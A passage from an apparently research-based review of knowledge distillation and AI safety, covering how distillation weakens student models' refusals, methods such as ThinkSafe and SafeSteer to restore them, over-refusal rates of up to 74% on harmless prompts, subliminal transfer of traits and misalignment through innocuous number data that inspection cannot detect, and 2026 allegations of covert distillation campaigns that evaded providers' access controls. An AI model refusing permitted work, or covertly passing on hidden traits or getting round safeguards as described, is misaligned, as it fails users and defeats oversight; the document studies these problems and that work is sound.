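| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Refusals weakened more with chat formatting than without it in every row. For example, Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 35.32 points with chat formatting and by 3.14 points without it.

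Budathoki and colleagues gave the teacher and student different formats and conclude that the student's format matters most. The next table shows the change in attack success rate, in points, on the test where each student had deteriorated most.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | +17.63 | +3.14 |
| Plain | Chat | −0.74 | +0.86 |
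| Chat | Plain | +1.26 | +2.29 |
| Chat | Chat | +27.57 | +35.32 |

The large losses all occur when the teacher and student use the same format. With a plain-format teacher, switching the Llama student from plain to chat format reduced the loss from 17.63 points to 1.26, the opposite of what the claim predicts. Averaged over the four Llama results, matching the formats added about 22 points to the loss, while using chat format for the student added only 6.

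The damage from using the plain format for both models may be specific to one setup, though. When the researchers reversed the KL divergence or combined both directions, Llama students trained in plain format stayed at about 12.5% on HarmBench, close to where they had started, while those trained in chat format still reached about 26%. The best-supported conclusion is that using the chat format for both models is harmful, and Budathoki and colleagues also call this combination the primary source of the loss.

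Mismatched formats may have done so little harm because those students learned less from their teachers, but the comparison does not report how helpful the students became. The small differences between the mismatched results mean little, because changing only the random seed in Cao and colleagues' experiments shifted harmful compliance by a median of 5 points.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling in plain format and deploying in chat format. This improves helpfulness less than distilling in chat format does. Helpfulness, measured by word overlap with reference answers, rose by 1.3 to 4.9 points with plain formatting and by 6.5 to 9.2 points with chat formatting. An equal mix of the two formats gave Gemma most of the helpfulness gain, but its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was still 38.9%.

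Plain-format training also appears to move some of the damage to plain-format prompts instead of preventing it. When tested in plain format, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% before plain-format distillation to 41.0% after it. Developers who release a model's weights cannot control how others format their prompts, so they need to test both formats.

### The limits of filtering

Filtering helped in Zhang and colleagues' study because some of the teacher's responses were doubtful, but it is less promising when all the data is harmless. Guo and colleagues compared examples whose updates conflict most with safety training, examples whose updates conflict least and a random selection, and all three did similar damage. This counts against earlier researchers' view that a few unusual examples with conflicting updates cause the damage.

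Restoring refusals afterwards may be easier. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples could bring them back. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without any training. Neither step could teach a model much about harm, so these results support the view that the model still had the relevant knowledge.

### Refusals written by the student

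In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use this remaining knowledge to produce the training data. They tell the student that a harmful prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning and answer. A guard model removes the responses it classifies as unsafe. The student then trains on the remaining responses without the added instruction, much as in prompt erasing. It also trains on its own answers to harmless prompts.

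Lee and colleagues justify this approach with a calculation of how far the training data pulls the student from its current behavior. Let p be the student's distribution and α the probability that the guard accepts its response. Restricting p to accepted responses and rescaling gives p⁺ = p/α. For any training distribution r that contains only accepted responses,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

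If the guard accepts 20% of the student's responses, the first term is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, regardless of who writes the data. The second term is zero only when the data matches the student's own accepted responses. Telling the student to refuse changes those responses somewhat, so the method has an advantage only if this change is smaller than the mismatch between an outside teacher's data and the student's accepted responses. A small divergence does not guarantee good results.

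They tested the method on Qwen3 models and DeepSeek's distilled students. They compared it mainly with SafeChain, which uses DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers; STAR-1, which uses 1,000 selected examples from a large teacher; and DirectRefusal, which uses refusals with a fixed line of reasoning. In the table, the harmful rate is the average across three tests, and over-refusal is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model refused.

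| Training | Qwen3-8B, harmful | Qwen3-8B, over-refusal | DeepSeek 8B student, harmful | DeepSeek 8B student, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 0.4% | 52.0% | 0.4% |
| SafeChain | 38.9% | 1.2% | 44.4% | 1.6% |
| STAR-1 | 18.3% | 6.8% | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.1% | 37.6% | 21.9% | 50.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% | 24.9% | 1.6% |

ThinkSafe was clearly the best method for Qwen3-8B. For DeepSeek's student, STAR-1 and DirectRefusal prevented more harmful responses than ThinkSafe but caused far more over-refusal. STAR-1 also lowered that student's average reasoning score from 67.7% to 64.5%, while ThinkSafe left it at 67.6%. DeepSeek's student started from a base model, so it may have had less safety training to draw on.

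Llama-Guard-3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged the harmful responses, which may flatter the method. Over-refusal had a different judge.

A teacher's size does not explain the reasoning losses, because Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when it trained on safety data from a DeepSeek student of similar size. Filtering without the instruction to refuse also failed. Lee and colleagues kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. A student that answers a prompt safely 20% of the time would pass that test once in 3,125 attempts, so the data consisted mostly of prompts the student already handled well.

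Training a student on refusals it wrote itself is not enough to prevent over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?*, Qwen3-8B still had an over-refusal rate of 74%. The outcome depends on the training answers to harmless prompts. In another comparison, replacing outside answers with the student's own lowered over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest increase in unsafe responses. Adding harmless prompts on the same topics as harmful ones cut false refusals of similar new prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, but refusals of their harmful counterparts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

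### Distilling only the words of a refusal

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) limits what the student can learn from its teacher. The method starts with the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding this direction to the internal state of a copy of the student at one layer turns the copy into a teacher that refuses almost everything, including, in one case, a request to explain who Larry Page is.

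Copying this teacher fully would make the student useless. Li and colleagues therefore find the 50 tokens that the added direction most consistently promotes, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The student writes its own responses to 100 harmful prompts, and at each position the loss compares it with the teacher on those tokens only:

L = Σ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over the 50 tokens, and p and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The next table shows the average attack success rate on seven tests, the average score on five general benchmarks, and the refusal rate on AlpacaEval's 805 harmless instructions, each before and after training.

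| Student | Attack success rate | General score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4% → 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6% → 1.2% |

The Qwen students became clearly safer with little loss of general ability, but the Llama students hardly improved. The general scores come from tests in which the model always output its most probable token. With random sampling, Llama-3.2-3B's general score fell from 60.1 to 55.6. Comparing the models on the whole vocabulary instead of 50 tokens harmed mathematics and programming more.

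Li and colleagues' low over-refusal figures are weaker evidence than ThinkSafe's. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and unlike XSTest, AlpacaEval contains few instructions that resemble harmful requests.

SafeSteer and ThinkSafe both need a student that can already refuse, so neither replaces the safety examples that a base model learns from. SafeSteer's students also started with attack success rates of only 3% to 5%. No one has yet tested whether 100 prompts and 50 tokens could repair a student like Gemma, whose rate rose above 50% after distillation.

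## Traits and errors that pass to the student unasked

Distillation can also pass on traits that the developer never chose. The easiest to notice is the teacher's name, which a student may give as its own when a user asks what it is. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls it self-identification confusion when a model claims to be another model.

### Copied names, habits and mistakes

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used jailbreak prompts to draw out models' false claims about their identity. For Alibaba's Qwen-Max-0919, responses related to Anthropic's Claude made up 32% of the samples under the study's stricter scoring. The model often said it refused to role-play, then called itself Claude. These prompts were adversarial, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. *STEMMA* (2026), a framework for testing whether models keep a consistent identity,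 notes that models answer direct questions about their identity adequately. A wrong name does not prove distillation, because pretraining text from the web can contain other assistants' conversations.

Zephyr's developers could search for stock phrases in UltraChat and remove them, but some of a teacher's habits are harder to find. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) measured whether models' responses were closer to DeepSeek-R1's than their base models' responses were. It tested two of DeepSeek's students and twelve models that other developers had trained from them. On two sets of prompts, all 14 models were closer, so the resemblance survived later training. The measure compares whole responses and cannot isolate phrases. In *Asking Back* (2026), students from three separately pretrained families picked up conversational habits from one Llama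 teacher. They learned a tendency to behave in a certain way rather than a fixed wording.

The best measurement of copied mistakes comes from *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026), in which small image, audio and text networks learned from a mix of correct labels and a teacher's probabilities. Control networks started from the same weights but had no teacher. In an image test, the students agreed with the teacher's wrong predictions about 12 percentage points more often than the controls did. On the images the teacher got right, the rise was only about 3 points, as implied by the teacher's 36% error rate and an overall rise in agreement of about 6 points.

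That teacher had learned from randomly altered images. Teachers trained on the original images fitted their training labels almost perfectly and passed on very little, raising agreement on errors by about 0.2 points. The imbalance is partly expected because two good networks already agree on most of the answers they get right, so their agreement on mistakes has more room to grow. The students also learned from full probabilities, so the size of the effect may not carry over to assistants trained on text.

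### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can look for names, phrases and mistakes in the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can also pass through data that never mention it, which they called subliminal learning. Their basic experiment had five steps:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers, such as "192, 437, 362".
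3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, but without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal and compare it with a control student, whose teacher had no such prompt.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal as its own. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the teacher wrote code or reasoning steps, and when the trait was misalignment instead of a preference.

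Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with 10,000 examples per student and also tested preferences for politicians. A control student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher told to love Trump named him in about 78%. The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Even with Qwen, some preferences shifted in the opposite direction from the teacher's. For example, students trained on numbers from dog-loving teachers named dogs less often than the control did.

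Inspecting the data would not have revealed the trait. A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control teacher's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The teacher and student generally need to share a base model for traits to pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note that the owl preference in the original study did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later researchers found only weak transfer between different base models.

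A simplified calculation suggests why the shared base matters. Suppose that the student's weights are θ and the teacher's are θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, ½‖JΔ‖², changes the student's weights by

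ηJᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between them is no longer small and the argument fails. The calculation assumes that the student trains on the teacher's exact outputs, and it doesn't show how strong the trait will become.

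In the owl experiment, the teacher differs in its prompt rather than its weights, but the effect seems similar. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that training shifts the student's internal states in a direction closely aligned with the teacher's trait.

The effect also goes beyond preferences and number sequences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer ordinary Alpaca instructions and removed anything related to counting or spelling. Training on 11,000 of these answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names.

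### How much of a teacher's weakened refusals passes on

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether a loss of safety can pass to a student in this way. They weakened the refusals of two assistants, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, to five measured degrees. They then trained a student, starting from the same original assistant, on each weakened teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. GPT-4.1 then judged each model's responses to 100 harmful requests.

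The transfer ratio is the share of the teacher's increase in attack success rate that appears in the student:

τ = (student of weakened teacher − control student) / (weakened teacher − unaltered teacher)

For the most weakened Qwen2.5 teacher, this is

(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61

The table leaves out the mildest degree, where the teachers changed too little for the ratio to mean much.

| Teacher's refusals | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio |
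|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| Second degree | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| Third degree | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Fourth degree | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Fifth degree | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

Qwen2.5's students became steadily less safe as their teachers did. Llama-2's students stayed close to the control until the teacher complied with nearly all harmful requests. Above that threshold, the ratio was 0.25 to 0.32. The lower figure, from the fourth degree, is more reliable because only 1% of the teacher's outputs were garbled at that degree, compared with 19% at the fifth.

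The Qwen2.5 student's 60% rate is based on 100 test prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 49.7% to 69.4%. If we treat the other three rates as exact, the ratio is between 0.50 and 0.72.

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals even with a sound teacher, but the control student accounts for that. It is less clear what in the answers carried the effect. A teacher with weakened refusals might also give fewer warnings when answering harmless questions, which would be a visible trace rather than a hidden signal. König and colleagues did not check whether altering the teacher in ways unrelated to refusal would have a similar effect.

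They left open whether the damage would build up if each student became the next teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that a different trait faded over successive generations. The original teachers expressed it in every output, the first students in 55.6% of outputs, and the tenth generation in 21.1%.

### The dispute over LoRA

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on how developers train the student. LoRA adds small matrices to a model, and the rank of these matrices limits how many independent directions the change to the weights can have.

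Nief and colleagues mainly tested favorite animals, along with some trees and bands, in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

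They did not test refusals, so their results do not directly contradict König and colleagues'. The results still raise a doubt, because König and colleagues trained every student with a form of LoRA at rank 16, and the transfer ratio could be much lower with full fine-tuning.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the peak at intermediate ranks came from using the same learning rate (the size of each update) for every rank. When they tuned it separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

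LoRA makes subliminal learning much easier but is not necessary for it. Feng and colleagues suggest that limiting how much the weights can change favors simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler change than memorizing thousands of number sequences. They chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer at each rank, so their percentages show what is possible rather than what a typical developer would see.

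In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) also altered their teachers by means other than a system prompt, so their evidence is closer to the refusal experiment. The teachers' traits passed to students under full fine-tuning in four model families, including Llama and Phi. This makes it less likely that König and colleagues' result depends entirely on LoRA, but their experiment still needs to be repeated with full fine-tuning.

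### Teachers from another family

In König and colleagues' experiment, the teacher and student started as the same model. Most distilled assistants learn from a model in a different family, as Alpaca, Vicuna and Orca did from OpenAI's models. A smaller student usually has different starting weights even when its teacher belongs to the same family. The ratio of 0.61 therefore does not estimate what a typical distilled assistant inherits.

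Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found noisier but still detectable transfer of traits when teacher and student came from different model families. More data made traits easier to identify. In their main experiment, which used a single family, the teacher's animal stood out from all the alternatives for 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000. A small trial run can therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale.

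Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes "hereditary traits" in fine-tuned Gemini models, such as negative emotion, and reports that filtering the training data often works poorly. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduces this problem across model families. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Conmy trained a Qwen base model on Gemma's answers to about 20,000 ordinary prompts, after removing every answer in which an AI judge detected negative emotion. The student still expressed more distress than one trained on a Llama model's answers, although its average distress score was only 0.68 out of 10.

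To test whether the student showed distress because it identified as Gemma, Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google and trained again. The new student no longer identified as Gemma, but it showed just as much distress.

Conmy also trained Llama-3.2-3B on data from Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Llama denied about 1% of such facts before training and 35% afterwards, even though a filter had removed the few examples related to China. The cause is still uncertain. Feng and colleagues report that in a similar experiment, the filtered data kept subtle traces of the trait that people and AI judges could often spot. If the same happened here, transfer between model families may work through meaning that the filters miss, and would not need shared weights.

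Adding better answers to the training data reduced the student's false denials, which deletion had failed to do. Conmy added 660 questions about China. The student's rate of false denials rose to 48% when Qwen answered them, but fell to about 5% when a more honest Gemma model did.

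## Copying commercial models without permission, and what happens to their safeguards

In 2026, American AI companies and US government agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale without permission. Anthropic also warned that students distilled from its Claude models were unlikely to keep the safeguards. The experiments on refusals help to assess this warning because they test what a student inherits from its teacher.

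### What developers allow and forbid

A company can distill its own models without anyone's permission. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which Google distilled from larger Gemini models to offer customers a fast, cheap option. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, also counts distillation as authorized when an open model's license permits it. Some developers sell distillation as a service. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that OpenAI offers tools for businesses to train custom versions of its models.

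The developer's terms of use limit what everyone else can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, adversarial distillation often breaks terms or licenses that restrict training on a model's outputs. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

Ownership of the teacher affects how the student can be trained, as well as whether the training is legal. A competitor usually gets only the teacher's text, while the owner can also use its token probabilities and internal activations, add the safety data used for the teacher, and run the student behind the same filters.

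It is legally unclear whether distilling a commercial model without permission counts as theft. Experts quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation as of June. Academics also commonly distill commercial models for research, which Toner described as largely accepted. The 2026 accusations, by contrast, are that companies building competing models secretly collected outputs on a large scale through fake accounts.

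### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic published the first detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on February 23, 2026. The company said three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

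Most of the requests involved programming, reasoning or using software tools. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, a form of AI feedback. Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table gives the report's minimum counts for five of them and daily averages calculated from those counts.

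| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

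The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly ran a service reselling access to American models through a shell company. Anthropic gave no counts for either.

These numbers are a rough guide to how much training data the companies obtained. Over one ten-day period, most of Zhipu's exchanges cleaned up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the answers as Kimi's and saved at least some of them for training. But transcripts that a company purchased would not appear in its count. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from another US think tank, describes Anthropic's earlier figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

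### The US agencies and OpenAI

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The six were StepFun and five companies that Anthropic had also accused: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

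The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Kobie (2026) reports in *What is AI distillation?* that the agencies also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique.

In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to extract its models' reasoning, which the company hides from users. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the activity to Moonshot but "did not offer hard evidence", according to Johnson's *OpenAI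 reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

OpenAI first saw this activity in the first week of July, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 15. The campaign therefore probably contributed little to K3, though it could have supplied data for later models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs.

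### Replies from the accused companies and China

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its report, and The Next Web reported that none of the six accused in September answered requests for comment.

Moonshot employee Randy Xian responded in July after White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable 5. Shen reports that Xian pointed out that Fable had come out on July 1 and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. The dates are a good reason to doubt that Fable 5 was a major source for K3, but they aren't evidence against the broader allegation that Moonshot had been collecting outputs from older American models since mid-2025.

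In April, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the accusations groundless and a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. China's Commerce Ministry later called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

In the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, as saying that distillation is common across the industry and that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. Tian accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. The article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, also reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had used their books without permission.

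Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate. Its dispute with Tian is about how the companies obtained the data, and Tian's general denial does not address the accounts and metadata that Anthropic described. The settlement weakens Anthropic's standing to complain but has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place. Anthropic also has competitive and policy interests at stake. In its February statement, it also argued for US export controls on AI chips (Fudan University memo, 2026).

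### Which safeguards a student could copy

In February, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". In September, it made the stronger claim that the safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorized lab distills Claude. Kratsios made a similar claim, according to RTTNews. Anthropic published no safety measurements of distilled models with either statement.

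Whether Anthropic is right depends on the kind of safeguard. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack. Others are separate programs and procedures. Anthropic describes classifiers that block suspicious requests, systems that link accounts to known organizations, and identity checks for some users. A student cannot learn these from Claude's answers.

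Suppose that a teacher complies with 10% of harmful requests, and that a filter stops 95% of those answers before users see them. The share that gets through is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

or 0.5%. A student that copied the teacher's refusals perfectly but ran without the filter would let through 10%, 20 times as much. If its developer released the weights, nobody could make other users add a filter.

A student can learn to refuse from a teacher's text, but the campaigns that Anthropic described mostly collected programming, tool use and reasoning, where a model seldom has reason to refuse. A student trained on such data would see almost no examples of Claude refusing. In the experiments on existing refusals, some students became less safe even when they were trained on a safe teacher's responses to harmful prompts.

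Anthropic's February claim is therefore plausible for the data it described. The September version is correct about filters and account controls but too broad for trained refusals. A few hundred examples can teach a base model to refuse many harmful requests, and a company that wanted Claude's refusals could collect them too.

A student trained on the same text learns the same things whether or not the teacher's owner gave permission. The student's developer can then add safety training, as Google can with a Gemini Flash model and Alibaba can with Qwen. A student that inherits no safeguards may therefore still get new ones, although they will reflect its own developer's priorities. For example, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its models to steer users away from such topics.

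Filters around a teacher can also limit what a student learns. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the model's safeguards interfered, then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it considered less protected.

This protection may be incomplete. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, though it gave no figures. The finding fits the view that a student gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and learns from its teacher how to use that knowledge. If so, filtering dangerous topics out of the teacher's answers would not be enough to keep the student safe.

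### What safety tests of these models can show

Some of the refusal experiments included models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was about as safe as small American models before Zhang, Liu and colleagues distilled it, so Alibaba could evidently train a model to refuse.

Qwen3-8B came out in the spring of 2025, while US agencies date Alibaba's distillation of Claude and GPT-5 to late 2025. Anthropic names Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as the models that benefited. Qwen3-8B can therefore serve only as a baseline for later versions.

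The DeepSeek student in Lee and colleagues' tests refused much less reliably than Qwen3-8B. It was distilled from DeepSeek's own R1 model, however, so its weak refusals are not evidence of how copying Claude affects a student's safeguards.

A high rate of unsafe answers from a newer Kimi, DeepSeek or Qwen model would not show that distillation was the cause. The developer might have done little safety training, or later training in reasoning or programming might have made the model less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Comparisons with American models may also be uneven. If researchers run the Chinese model from downloaded weights but use the American one through its developer's service, the American model may have the added protection of its developer's filters.

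If Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, researchers who tested either company's models through its own service during that period may have partly tested Claude.

To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would need two versions of the same model that differ only in whether the training data included Claude's answers:

effect = unsafe rate with Claude's answers − unsafe rate without them

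Suppose the version of the student trained on Claude's answers complies with 40% of harmful requests, the version trained without them complies with 38%, and Claude complies with 5%. The student trained on Claude's answers is 35 points worse than Claude, but distillation accounts for only 2 of those points. The second version should be trained on the same number of answers from other sources, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals no matter who wrote the data.

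Only the accused companies could run this comparison on their own models. Anthropic could run a similar one by distilling Claude into an open model, as it seems to have done in its research on capabilities, and publishing the student's refusal rates before and after distillation.

### How much distillation contributes to capability

Anthropic said that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The US agencies went further, claiming that distillation forms the core of the companies' strategy. Neither estimated how much distillation contributed, as EconoTimes notes of the September disclosures.

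There is good reason to think that copying could contribute a lot to a student's capability. Later students gained much more from a teacher's written reasoning than Gudibande and colleagues' students gained from broad imitation in 2023. That study found that broad imitation added little capability, which suggested that developers had little to fear from it. DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 students on 800,000 responses, and Anthropic counted almost 190 times as many exchanges by Alibaba. Anthropic also reports significant gains from distillation in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it did not say how large the gains were.

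In February, however, Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the data used to train the R1 students. According to The Next Web, the US agencies also objected that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data from distillation. Without an estimate of that cost, we can't tell how misleading the figure was.

Benchmark trends don't settle the question either. SCSP compared the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns date from at least late 2024, near the end of the period when the lead was shrinking, and the lead grew while the campaigns allegedly continued. The campaigns alone are therefore unlikely to explain how Chinese developers caught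 up, though the lead might have grown more without them. SCSP also credits Chinese developers with real engineering advances, and says that benchmarks cannot separate these from the effects of distillation.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a similar case. Anthropic warned that the model's hacking abilities rivaled those of Claude Mythos (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). But Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos, which is not publicly available. Zhipu may have learned from weaker American models, but it is unlikely to have matched Mythos by copying it directly.

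Better defenses could provide more evidence of how much the accused companies depend on copying Claude. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If copying Claude is essential to these companies, their progress should slow unless they find other sources. Continued progress would be harder to interpret, because they could have switched to other American models, bought transcripts or relied on data they already had.
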